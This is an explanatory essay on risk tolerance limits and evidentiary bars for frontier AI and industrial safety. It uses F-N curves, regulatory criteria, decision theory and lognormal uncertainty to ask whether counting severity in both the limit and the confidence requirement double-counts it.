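# Whether AI safety rules count the severity of harm twice, in the risk limit and in the proof required

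## What are a risk tolerance limit and an evidentiary bar?

A risk tolerance limit is the highest probability or yearly frequency of a given harm that a rule accepts. An evidentiary bar is how strong the evidence must be before a regulator or a company accepts that a system meets the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators of nuclear plants, ships, aircraft and space launches already mandate or recommend numerical limits. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, governments and companies stressed the importance of thresholds above which the risk from an AI system would be unacceptable.

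The severity of a harm can affect both the risk limit and the evidentiary bar. A regulator can set a lower maximum probability for an accident that kills thousands than for one that kills ten, and can also ask for better proof that the system meets the lower maximum. Doing both may count the severity of the harm twice.

### Probability, severity and the limit

Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Likelihood means probability, a convention that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes from the international standards for risk management. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. It is measured in deaths, injuries or money, and sometimes only described with words such as "severe". The examples below use deaths because they are comparatively easy to count, but a full set of rules would also have to deal with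 harms that are hard to count, such as disruption to a society.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, while a yearly frequency can exceed 1. For rare events the two are nearly equal, so an accident with a frequency of 0.01 a year has about a 1% chance of happening in any one year. For common events they differ. *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook chapter from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, deaths average 0.01 a year. With 10 million, they average 100 a year. Each accident still kills one person, so accidents become more frequent but not more severe. The limits at issue here sort accidents by how many people a single accident kills, so 100 separate car deaths count as 100 accidents with one death each.

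A tolerance limit sets the maximum frequency allowed for harm of a given severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft in regular service flies thousands of hours a year, so a limit of one in a billion per year would be thousands of times stricter. The limits in the examples below are all per year.

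### The true risk and the estimate of it

Anyone who checks a system against a limit has to work from an estimate, just as police have to judge a car's true speed from a radar reading. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to judging whether things conform to specified limits, uses the example of a road with a limit of 100 km/h and a radar whose error has a standard deviation of 2%. At a reading of exactly 100 km/h, the chance that the driver was speeding is only about one half. The guide therefore calculates the lowest reading at which it is at least 99.9% probable that the driver broke the limit. On a bell curve, that probability corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so the reading *v* must satisfy *v* − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02*v*, which gives about 107 km/h.

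The speed limit is still 100 km/h, so a driver at a true 103 is breaking the law but will probably not get a ticket. OIML calls the 100, which applies to true speeds, the tolerance limit. It calls the 107, which applies to readings, the acceptance limit, and the gap between them a guard band. Safety engineers use the term safety margin for a gap they deliberately leave between an estimated risk and a limit to cover error in the estimate.

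On the road the gap favours the driver, because the police have to prove the offence. If the driver instead had to prove, with the same radar and to the same 99.9%, that the car was within the limit, the reading would have to be about 94 km/h or lower. A car truly travelling at 97 km/h would usually fail this stricter test despite obeying the law. A developer who must show that a system is safe before releasing it is in the same position as a driver who has to prove this. Moving the acceptance limit to reduce wrongful approvals increases wrongful refusals, whereas a more accurate radar reduces both.

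The true risk of a technical system is harder to measure than the speed of a car. Roughly, it is how often the harm would occur if the actual system ran for a very long time under its conditions of use. Nobody can observe this frequency for a rare catastrophe, so analysts estimate it from past accidents, models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues point out that for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, past incidents supply little data, so estimates must draw mostly on modelling and judgement, which are less reliable. Unlike a measurement of a car's speed, these estimates have no known margin of error.

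An evidentiary bar sets how sure we must be of an estimate of risk, just as the 99.9% sets how sure we must be of the radar reading. It can be a percentage like that one or a required amount of work. For example, ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in cars, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, specify how rigorous the safety work must be for a given level of risk.

### Reading an F-N graph

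When an accident at one installation could kill one person or ten thousand, a single number is a poor limit, so regulators often draw a line on an F-N graph instead. The horizontal axis shows N, a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department's *Societal Risk Curve* (2007), a graph from a study of a sewage disinfection plant, runs from 1 to 10,000 deaths and from one accident in a hundred years to one in a billion years. To fit such wide ranges, both axes are logarithmic, which means each equal step multiplies the value by ten.

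TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds a curve from two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people with a probability of 1 in 100 a year and one that kills 100 people with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. For any N up to 10, both accidents count, so F is 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. For N from 11 to 100, only the larger accident counts, and F drops to 0.001. Above 100, F is zero. The curve is a staircase going down to the right. It can never go up, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

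The limit is a separate line on the same graph, and a system passes if its curve stays under that line all the way along. TU Delft's general formula for the line is

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C is the accepted frequency of accidents with one or more deaths and α fixes how steeply the line falls. Hong Kong's graph has three regions. Between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" lies a band with the label ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", where operators must go on reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. One line is enough for the present purpose.

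If C = 0.01 and α = 1, for example, the limit is 0.01/N per year. The table shows this limit alongside TU Delft's system with two possible accidents.

| Deaths (N or more) | Example limit, per year | System with two accidents, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | none |

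The system fails because its accident frequency is eleven times the limit at 10 deaths and ten times the limit at 100. If its operator made both accidents eleven times rarer, the curve would just touch the line at 10 deaths and pass below it at 100.

The rows for 100 deaths and 10,000 deaths matter most for the dispute. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths and 1 in 1,000,000 a year for 10,000 deaths, so when deaths rise a hundredfold, the accepted frequency falls a hundredfold. Some real limits fall faster.

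The example is an illustration, not an AI rule. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, criteria for acceptable risk in frontier AI are most often capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer must add safeguards. These thresholds don't state a likelihood or severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally in terms of probability and severity.

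### Two senses of "confidence"

People usually express an evidentiary bar as a level of confidence, and the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In safety arguments, confidence means a degree of belief in a claim. A developer may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expresses confidence in the main claim of such an argument as a probability. The claim may also contain a probability, and the two can be confused. The paper gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow and whose forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20. The forecaster can say that tomorrow is likely to be sunny and add that the forecast deserves 95% confidence, because 95% is how often such forecasts have been right.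 It is not the chance of sun tomorrow.

Under the example limit, the claim might be that accidents with 10,000 or more deaths will happen less often than once in a million years. Confidence is the probability that this claim is true. One person might be 60% confident in it and another 99%, even though the limit is the same for both.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer can trade the strength of its claim against its confidence in that claim. For example, it can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all and accept lower confidence, or claim only that the probability of a harm that kills more than a given number of people is at most some percentage, and have higher confidence. A regulator who fixes only the claim, or only the confidence, therefore leaves the developer considerable freedom to choose the other.

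A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repeated experiments, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). Because the 95% describes the method, it does not follow that one particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* calls this inference a common fallacy. Assigning a probability to one particular range also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in.

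The radar example shows why the prior matters. A range of about 4 km/h either side of the reading will contain the true speed of roughly 95 cars in 100. If the radar reads 107 km/h for a lorry whose engine limiter holds it to 90, the procedure gives a range of about 103 to 111. It is still a sound 95% procedure, but nobody who knows about the limiter should be 95% confident that the lorry's speed lies in that range. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how people interpret results like this, reports misunderstandings in every population researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and a good deal of education.

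Someone deciding whether to approve a system wants a degree of belief about that system. From here on, "confidence" means this degree of belief unless it is described as "statistical".

### The objection and the short reply

Barrett and colleagues hold that the more safety-critical a system is, the higher the required confidence in a safety claim must be. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, which they would do by setting a lower risk limit. They add that some regulators also choose to be more risk-averse as the harm grows. A rule uses severity-scaled confidence if, for graver harms, it sets a lower limit and also demands higher confidence.

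Consider two systems under the example limit. One could cause an accident that kills 100 people, and its limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The other could cause an accident that kills 10,000 people, and its limit is 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Suppose that, for each system, the evidence justifies 90% confidence that it meets its limit. A regulator who requires 90% confidence for the smaller harm and 99% for the larger will approve the first system and refuse the second. The objection is that the regulator has no good reason to treat them differently, because the second system's limit is already 100 times lower to account for the greater harm. If that is not low enough, the regulator can lower the limit further, so that everyone can see how much weight severity carries. Raising the standard of proof as well counts the same severity again and hides how much extra weight it gets.

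A risk tolerance limit concerns how often an accident would really happen, while an evidentiary bar concerns how likely we are to be wrong in thinking it that rare. Writing "one in a million" into a rule does not make an estimate of one in a million more trustworthy, just as lowering the speed limit outside a school does not make the radar more accurate. OIML's guide treats the choices of tolerance limit and acceptance limit as policy decisions that depend on consequences, though its examples are gauge blocks and grocery scales rather than catastrophes.

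The reply works best if the limit is a bound on the true risk, but not everyone defines it that way. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable *estimated* risk. On that definition, a regulator compares one estimate with one limit, so any allowance for error has to be built into the limit or into how analysts produce the estimate. But even someone who accepts the distinction between the world and our knowledge of it can still ask for 90% confidence in both cases, because the distinction alone doesn't explain why severity should change both requirements.

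## How much does a tolerance limit already allow for severity?

The steepness of a limit line determines how much rarer an accident must be as it gets deadlier. On logarithmic axes, a limit of C / N^α has a slope of −α. TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and one of −2 risk averse. When deaths rise tenfold, the accepted frequency falls tenfold on the risk-neutral line and a hundredfold on the risk-averse line.

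### Two lines through one British point

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Britain, has published one point from which to draw such a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes that the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from a judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

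A line needs a slope as well as a point, and HSE refers readers to a separate discussion of how to extrapolate to other numbers of deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumes a slope of −1. That gives a limit of 0.01/N, the example used earlier, because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. A slope of −2 through the same point gives a limit of 0.5/N², because 50² × 1/5,000 = 0.5. The Dutch criterion for industrial hazards, which TU Delft gives as 0.001/N², also has a slope of −2 but is much lower.

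| Deaths (N or more) | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 5 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The slopes are easiest to understand through expected deaths, which are the frequency of an accident multiplied by the number of people it kills. If a plant can have only one type of accident, at exactly the frequency the limit accepts, a slope of −1 allows an average of one death a century whatever the size of the accident. An accident that kills 50 people causes 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year, and one that kills 10,000 causes 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

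With a slope of −2, the accident that kills 50 may still cause 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the accident that kills 10,000 may cause only 0.00005, or an average of one death every 20,000 years. The operator of the more dangerous plant must therefore keep expected deaths 200 times lower. This limit is stricter on catastrophes than one that counts every expected death equally.

When two limit lines cross, the steeper one is stricter only for accidents larger than the crossing point. At 10 deaths, the British line with a slope of −2 allows accidents five times as often as the line with a slope of −1, because the two cross at 50 deaths. The Dutch criterion is stricter at every size because it also starts lower. At 50 deaths it is 500 times stricter than the British point, with a factor of 10 from its lower starting value at one death and a factor of 50 from its slope. *Societal risk criteria*,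 an article by the risk consultancy Risktec, reports that regulators' limits differ by a factor of more than 100 and finds the Dutch limit so restrictive that its merits are in question.

Dutch authorities use their line as a reference value rather than an automatic pass or fail. They have to justify accepting a facility whether it exceeds the line or stays below it.

### Many possible accidents under one line

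The rule that a slope of −1 keeps expected deaths constant holds only for a system with a single type of accident. Real plants can have both small and large accidents. In his slides *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj compares two systems that only just meet a limit of 0.01/N. A system with one type of accident, exactly on the line, has 0.01 expected deaths a year. A system whose curve touches the line at every whole number of deaths has 0.075, which is 7.5 times as many.

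On an F-N curve, F(1), F(2) and F(3) all include an accident that kills exactly three people, so adding up every value of F counts that accident three times, once for each death. The sum of F over all values of N is therefore the expected number of deaths. For a curve that follows the line up to 1,000 deaths, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075.

If the only possible accident kills 1,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the curve is flat, with F at 0.00001 for every N up to 1,000. These values sum to only 0.01, and most of the area under the limit line is unused.

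Extending the full curve from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths adds another 0.023 expected deaths a year, and each further tenfold extension adds the same amount. With a slope of −1, a system's expected deaths a year can therefore grow without bound as the curve extends. A slope of −2 caps them at about 1.64 times C, because the sum of C/N² never exceeds that value.

### The charge of inconsistency

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limits of this kind can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. The conclusions can be unreasonable because the verdict depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Under Høj's limit, a system with 0.075 expected deaths a year passes, while one with 0.011 fails because its only type of accident happens 10% more often than the line accepts.

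The inconsistency appears when a regulator assesses two systems together. If each is just tolerable on its own, the pair should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample in which each system has a limit of 1/N. One system has accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 at 0.01 a year, so each is exactly at its limit. The limit for the pair is 2/N, which allows accidents killing at least 10 people at 0.2 a year and at least 100 at 0.02 a year. The pair's frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01, so its curve never exceeds 55% of the limit.

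Two systems that each fail can therefore pass when they are assessed together. Suppose both accidents happen one and a half times as often. Each system now exceeds its own limit by half and fails. For the two systems together, accidents with 10 or more deaths have a frequency of 0.165, below the limit of 0.2, and those with 100 or more have a frequency of 0.015, below the limit of 0.02. The pair passes, although neither system has become safer.

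Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. This removes the inconsistency, because average harms add up. But someone still has to decide whether an accident that kills 1,000 people does 1,000 times as much harm as one that kills a single person, or more.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

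Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares two risks to a group of 1,000 people. In the first, each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies at once, and otherwise nobody does. Both risks cause one death on average, and each person's chance of surviving is the same. If people cared only about their own chance of surviving, they would pay the same to remove either risk. The moral case for treating the two risks alike is that officials should save as many lives as they can, without valuing a life more because others are lost with it.

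Albert Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), an article mainly about overcautious risk estimates, are "extremely skeptical" that a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths. They grant that a large accident attracts more public attention, but find it far from obvious that the total loss is greater. They also point out that if harm rises with the square of the number killed in one accident, as one version of the opposing view holds, then an accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as a million separate deaths. Society should then do no more to prevent the million deaths than to prevent the accident.

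A slope of −2 implies that harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, and Høj works out what this would mean in money. If one death in an ordinary accident counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 700 million, and the accident as a whole carries 69 billion francs of harm beyond the ordinary value of the lives. For 1,000 deaths, that additional harm is nearly 7 trillion francs. An accident with about 3,800 deaths would then be a greater loss than everything the world produces in a year, which Høj puts at under 100 trillion francs. No industrial accident with that death toll would plausibly do so much damage.

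The usual justification for a slope of −2 is the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths, but survey evidence for that aversion is weak. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies that asked people to choose between policies with the same average number of deaths but different chances of a very bad outcome. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, 3 show aversion to it and 3 are mixed.

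Wording can also reverse the answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% preferred the certain result when the options described lives saved, but 78% preferred to gamble when the options described deaths. These choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than 1,000 lives, so they don't show that the public would welcome a catastrophe. But they do make public preference a poor basis for choosing any particular slope.

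Professionals may lean the other way. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, asked staff at a French nuclear safety institute how far the probability of an accident would have to fall for the risk to halve. A risk-neutral person would say by half. At most 30% of the 37 questionnaires had risk-neutral answers throughout, and the rest implied that the probability must fall by more than half. But respondents found the questions very hard, and Momal suspects that many applied a formula rather than reporting a judgement.

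A better argument for steep slopes is that large accidents do damage beyond the deaths. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* describes hazards that could harm the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government, and provoke a political response. Accidents with many deaths are a typical example. The US president and vice president do not travel together, because losing both at once would harm the country more than losing them at different times. Risktec makes a similar point about companies, some of which never recover from an accident with many deaths.

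Recovery matters most for the largest losses. Rheinberger and Treich discuss the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's comparison between a certainty that 200 people will die and a one in a million chance that 200 million will. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. His argument is persuasive because the rest of the country can care for the injured and rebuild after an accident that kills 200, but it might not be able to after losing most of its people.

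However, the argument gives little reason to treat 1,000 deaths as close to 100 times worse than 100 deaths. It supports a line that gets steeper at very large numbers of deaths better than it supports a constant slope of −2 from one death upwards. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents instead of using a steeper slope to stand in for them. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE similarly preferred to judge sites by their expected deaths, noting that research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to scale.

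### Extending the lines to everyone alive

For an accident that kills all 8 billion people on Earth, the British line with a slope of −1 gives a limit of 0.01 / 8 billion, or about 1 in 800 billion a year. With a slope of −2, the limit is 0.5 / (8 billion)², or about 1 in 130 billion billion a year. The two limits differ by a factor of 200 at 10,000 deaths and by a factor of 160 million at 8 billion. The choice of slope therefore matters little near the British point but largely determines the limit for an accident this large.

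These figures are only arithmetic, and no regulator has endorsed them. HSE states that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Ministers accepted a risk to the people around Canvey Island, and the country would have survived an accident there. We can infer little from that decision about what they would accept for a risk to everyone. Hong Kong's graph stops at 10,000 deaths. TU Delft's general description of a limit line also allows for a cut-off at some number of deaths, so engineers need not assume that the same formula applies to any number of deaths.

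Counting deaths may not be enough at this scale. A limit of 1 in 800 billion keeps expected deaths at 0.01 a year, the same as for an accident that kills 50. That calculation leaves out the loss of any chance of recovery and of the people who would otherwise have been born later. Anyone who thinks these losses matter would want a lower limit than the slope of −1 gives, but the British point doesn't determine how much lower.

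### How much of the severity is in the limit

The slope measures how much a limit already allows for severity. With a slope of 0, severity makes no difference, so a regulator would accept an accident that kills 10,000 people as often as one that kills 100. With a slope of −1, severity counts in proportion to deaths, and with a slope of −2, it counts in proportion to the square of deaths. On Momal's reading, the line that the nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed in 1967 for deciding where to build reactors has a slope of about −1.5, although Farmer's graph plotted radioactive releases rather than deaths.

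For the two systems that could kill 100 and 10,000 people, the British line with a slope of −1 sets a limit 100 times lower for the deadlier one, which is just enough to keep expected deaths equal. Saying that this fully counts severity assumes that 10,000 deaths in one accident are exactly 100 times as bad as 100 deaths. A regulator who thinks they are more than 100 times as bad can reasonably say that the limit doesn't fully account for severity. Under the Dutch criterion, the limit for the deadlier system is 10,000 times lower, so its expected deaths must be 100 times lower. A Dutch regulator who asked for still more caution because of the number of deaths would have to explain why this was not already enough.

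## Does it matter how uncertain a probability is, once its average is known?

A regulator who has already set a stricter limit for more severe harms may still hesitate over a grave harm because its frequency is so uncertain. The standard answer in decision theory is that this uncertainty needs no separate allowance. The regulator should average the possible values of the risk, weighting each by its likelihood, and compare this mean estimate with the limit.

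Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend this method for regulating cancer risks. In one of their examples, scientists have two sets of assumptions about a chemical. The first implies a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 and has a 90% chance of being right. The second implies 1 in 10,000 and has a 10% chance. The mean estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000. This is almost twice the more likely figure, because it accounts for the 10% chance that the risk is ten times higher, but only about a fifth of the higher figure, which most US agencies would have used at the time.

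### The two chemicals

Nichols and Zeckhauser then ask which of two chemicals a person should choose exposure to. Chemical A carries a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's average risk is therefore 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, half of A's. Many people would still pick A, because B might turn out to be ten times as dangerous.

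The risk from B is like drawing two tickets. The first comes from a set of 20, one of which marks the chemical as dangerous. The second comes from a set of 1,000, one of which means cancer if the chemical is dangerous. Of the 20,000 equally likely combinations, one leads to cancer, compared with the equivalent of two in 20,000 for A.

Risk aversion doesn't change this. A risk-averse homeowner may pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100, because losing the house would hurt far more than a thousand times as much as losing $100. That reasoning depends on losses of different sizes, but the person choosing between the chemicals faces the same two outcomes either way, cancer or no cancer. Cancer is equally bad with both chemicals, so only its total probability matters.

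Not everyone accepts that probabilities can be averaged like this. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a reply to critics of cautious risk estimates, cites psychologists who dispute that people should treat a known risk of 1 in 100,000 the same as an even chance of 2 in 100,000 or zero. A preference for the known risk is called ambiguity aversion. Someone who chose A for this reason would be accepting twice the average risk of cancer to know the risk exactly.

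### When many people face the same unknown

Now suppose that the chemicals are rival pesticides and that a million people will be exposed to whichever one the regulator allows. At the stated risks, A causes about 100 cancers a year. B has a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of causing about 1,000, for an average of 50. (Nichols and Zeckhauser print 10 and 100 cases instead of 100 and 1,000, which would fit 100,000 people.)

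Each person still does better with B. The regulator, however, now faces more than two possible outcomes. If B is dangerous for one person, it is dangerous for all million, so uncertainty about the probability becomes uncertainty about the number of cancers. Risk aversion can then matter, and how much depends on how harm rises with the number of victims.

If harm is proportional to the number of cancers, as a slope of −1 implies, B is better, because its expected harm is 50 units and A's is 100. If harm rises with the square of the number, as a slope of −2 implies, A is better. Its harm is 100², or 10,000, while B's expected harm is 5% of 1,000², or 50,000, which is five times as much. The two are equal if harm rises with the number of cancers to the power of about 1.3.

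So a regulator who gives extra weight to large numbers of deaths can coherently prefer A, but that extra weight is also the reason for making a limit line steep. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that even if deaths in one large accident are worse than separate deaths, this doesn't justify inflating the estimate of the risk. They compare two reading programmes, one of which works better for poor students. Someone who cares more about poor students' progress should give that progress more weight, not pretend that the programme works better than it does. By the same reasoning, the regulator should express the extra weight through the slope of the limit and leave the risk estimate unchanged.

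If an accident at one plant would kill 10,000 people, deciding whether to accept that risk is more like one person's choice than the pesticide regulator's. In any year the accident will almost certainly happen once or not at all, and it would kill the same number however well its probability was known. Its severity multiplies every possible value of the probability equally, so severity alone gives no reason to prefer a known risk to an uncertain one with the same average probability. A hundred plants with the same untested design are more like the pesticide. If the design has a flaw, all of them have it, so several accidents become much more likely.

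### How low confidence raises the average

The argument so far assumes that the regulator knows the average. But the average depends on how uncertain the estimate is, so weak evidence can make a system fail the risk limit even when the best guess is that it is safe.

Finkel gives a simple case in which the best estimate of a risk is one death a year, with a 60% chance of being right. There is a 20% chance that the true figure is ten times lower and a 20% chance that it is ten times higher. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the mean is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.62 deaths a year. The mean is higher than the best estimate because the true figure could be nine deaths above that estimate but only 0.9 below it.

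Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked through the same effect for computer-controlled safety equipment. They used the classes in IEC 61508, an international standard that sorts safety functions by how often they fail when needed. Safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) covers average failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01, and SIL 1, the next class down, covers 0.01 to 0.1.

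They described an assessor's uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. On an ordinary scale this produces a hump at low values and a long tail of high ones. If μ is the centre of the bell curve and *s* is its standard deviation, called the spread here, then

most likely value = exp(μ − *s*²)

mean = exp(μ + *s*²/2)

Dividing the mean by the most likely value gives exp(1.5*s²), where s is the spread. The two are equal when there is no spread. The mean is about nine times the most likely value at a spread of 1.2, and about 76 times at 1.7.

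Bloomfield and colleagues held the most likely failure probability at 0.003, well inside SIL 2, and varied the spread of the curve around it. Their narrowest curve has a mean of 0.004, which gives about 99% confidence that the system is in SIL 2 or better. Their widest has a mean of 0.01, right on the boundary with SIL 1, and gives about 67% confidence. If confidence is any lower than that, the mean falls in SIL 1, even though the most likely value is still 0.003. One part of IEC 61508 requires only 70% confidence in data on hardware failures, which in this example would leave the mean barely inside SIL 2.

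They think this justifies safety assessors' habit of treating a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2, because of the uncertainties. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, doubts about how carefully the developers had produced the protection software led to a reliability claim ten times weaker.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the uncertainty is lopsided. If it were symmetrical on a linear scale, a wider spread would not change the mean. Lopsidedness is plausible for rare failures because the true probability cannot be below zero but can easily be several times the estimate. The second assumption is that the most likely value stays fixed as the spread grows. El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, objects to relying on the mean alone because a narrow estimate and a wide one can have the same mean and so look identical. If two lognormal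 estimates have the same mean, the wider one must have a lower most likely value, which offsets its longer tail.

Bloomfield and colleagues also tested how real assessors express doubt. They asked 12 experts from several European countries to estimate the failure probability of a safety system taken from a nuclear research project. The experts gave estimates after a 20-minute presentation, after a chance to ask for more information, after seeing what the others had been told, and after discussing their judgements. Three experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, yet their judgements implied a failure probability of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1.

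Both can be true. Someone who is 90% sure that the failure probability is 0.001, and thinks that otherwise it is 0.091, has a mean of 0.01. About nine-tenths of that mean comes from the 10% chance of being badly wrong. Twelve people judging one system can't establish how assessors in general behave, and Bloomfield and colleagues use the exercise mainly to support their choice of a lopsided curve. But for any assessor, 90% confidence doesn't determine the mean without some account of the other 10% or a worst-case assumption about it. The same paper also works out that worst case.

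A developer can lower the mean probability without changing the system, because successful tests and years of operation without failure make high values less plausible. A regulator who compares the mean with the limit therefore already penalises weak evidence. The penalty depends on how far the risk could exceed the best guess, not on how many people an accident would kill.

### Why agencies often prefer a high percentile

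Many regulators use an upper-percentile rule, which applies the limit to a high percentile of the risk estimate, such as the 95th, rather than to its mean. The true risk has a 95% chance of not exceeding the 95th percentile, so requiring that percentile to be below the limit amounts to requiring 95% confidence that the system meets the limit.

Finkel reads the choice of percentile as a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Someone who summarises a risk by its 95th percentile accepts a 5% chance that the estimate is too low and a 95% chance that it is too high, which makes sense if an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Choosing the median, the value with half the probability on either side, treats the two errors as equally bad. The mean, unlike either percentile, takes account of how large the error might be.

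According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Resource Constraints and Risk Management* (1986), using mean estimates would minimise society's losses from errors, but regulators have reasons to lean towards caution. The public tends to forget a risk that an agency has controlled too strictly, even if the cost continues, while victims may draw attention to one it controlled too loosely. Caution also protects people when an agency considers one risk in isolation. But if the money or staff time for all risks is limited, spending too much on an exaggerated risk leaves less for a real one.

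Nichols and Zeckhauser show how cautious estimates can reverse priorities. If one substance is truly twice as dangerous as another, and an agency overestimates the first risk by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10, the less dangerous substance will appear 2.5 times as dangerous as the other. Since overestimates are usually largest where knowledge is poorest, cautious estimates tend to push regulators towards the most uncertain risks rather than the greatest ones.

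Exaggeration also builds up when analysts multiply several cautious figures. Finkel calculates that if a risk is the product of three lognormal quantities with equal spreads, using the 95th percentile of each gives a result at the 99.8th percentile of the overall estimate. The chance of underestimating the risk is then about 0.2%, rather than the intended 5%.

### When the percentile is laxer than the mean

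A 95th percentile can be less strict than a mean, as a small change to chemical B shows. If the chance that B is dangerous were 6%, its 95th percentile would be 1 in 1,000, ten times A's risk. If the chance were 4%, the 95th percentile would be zero, because there would be a 96% chance of no risk. The mean would fall only from 6 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. At 4%, the 95th percentile would be zero even if a dangerous B gave cancer to everyone who touched it.

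Unlike a percentile, the mean depends on how bad the values beyond that percentile are, because it weights every value, however unlikely, by its probability.

For a lognormal estimate, the 95th percentile is exp(μ + 1.645*s*), since 95% of a bell curve lies below 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. Dividing by the mean gives

95th percentile / mean = exp(1.645*s* − *s*²/2)

At small spreads the first term is larger, so the percentile is above the mean. But the second term grows with the square of the spread, and once the spread passes about 3.3 the percentile is below the mean. The percentile is never more than about 3.9 times the mean. The last column of the table gives the confidence that a system meets the limit when its mean estimate is exactly at the limit.

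| Spread | 95th percentile, relative to the median | Mean, relative to the median | 95th percentile, relative to the mean | Confidence when the mean is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 1.1 times | 2.0 times | 60% |
| 1.2 | 7.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 73% |
| 2 | 27 times | 7.4 times | 3.6 times | 84% |
| 3 | 139 times | 90 times | 1.5 times | 93% |
| 3.3 | 228 times | 232 times | 0.98 times | 95% |
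| 4 | 720 times | about 3,000 times | 0.24 times | 98% |

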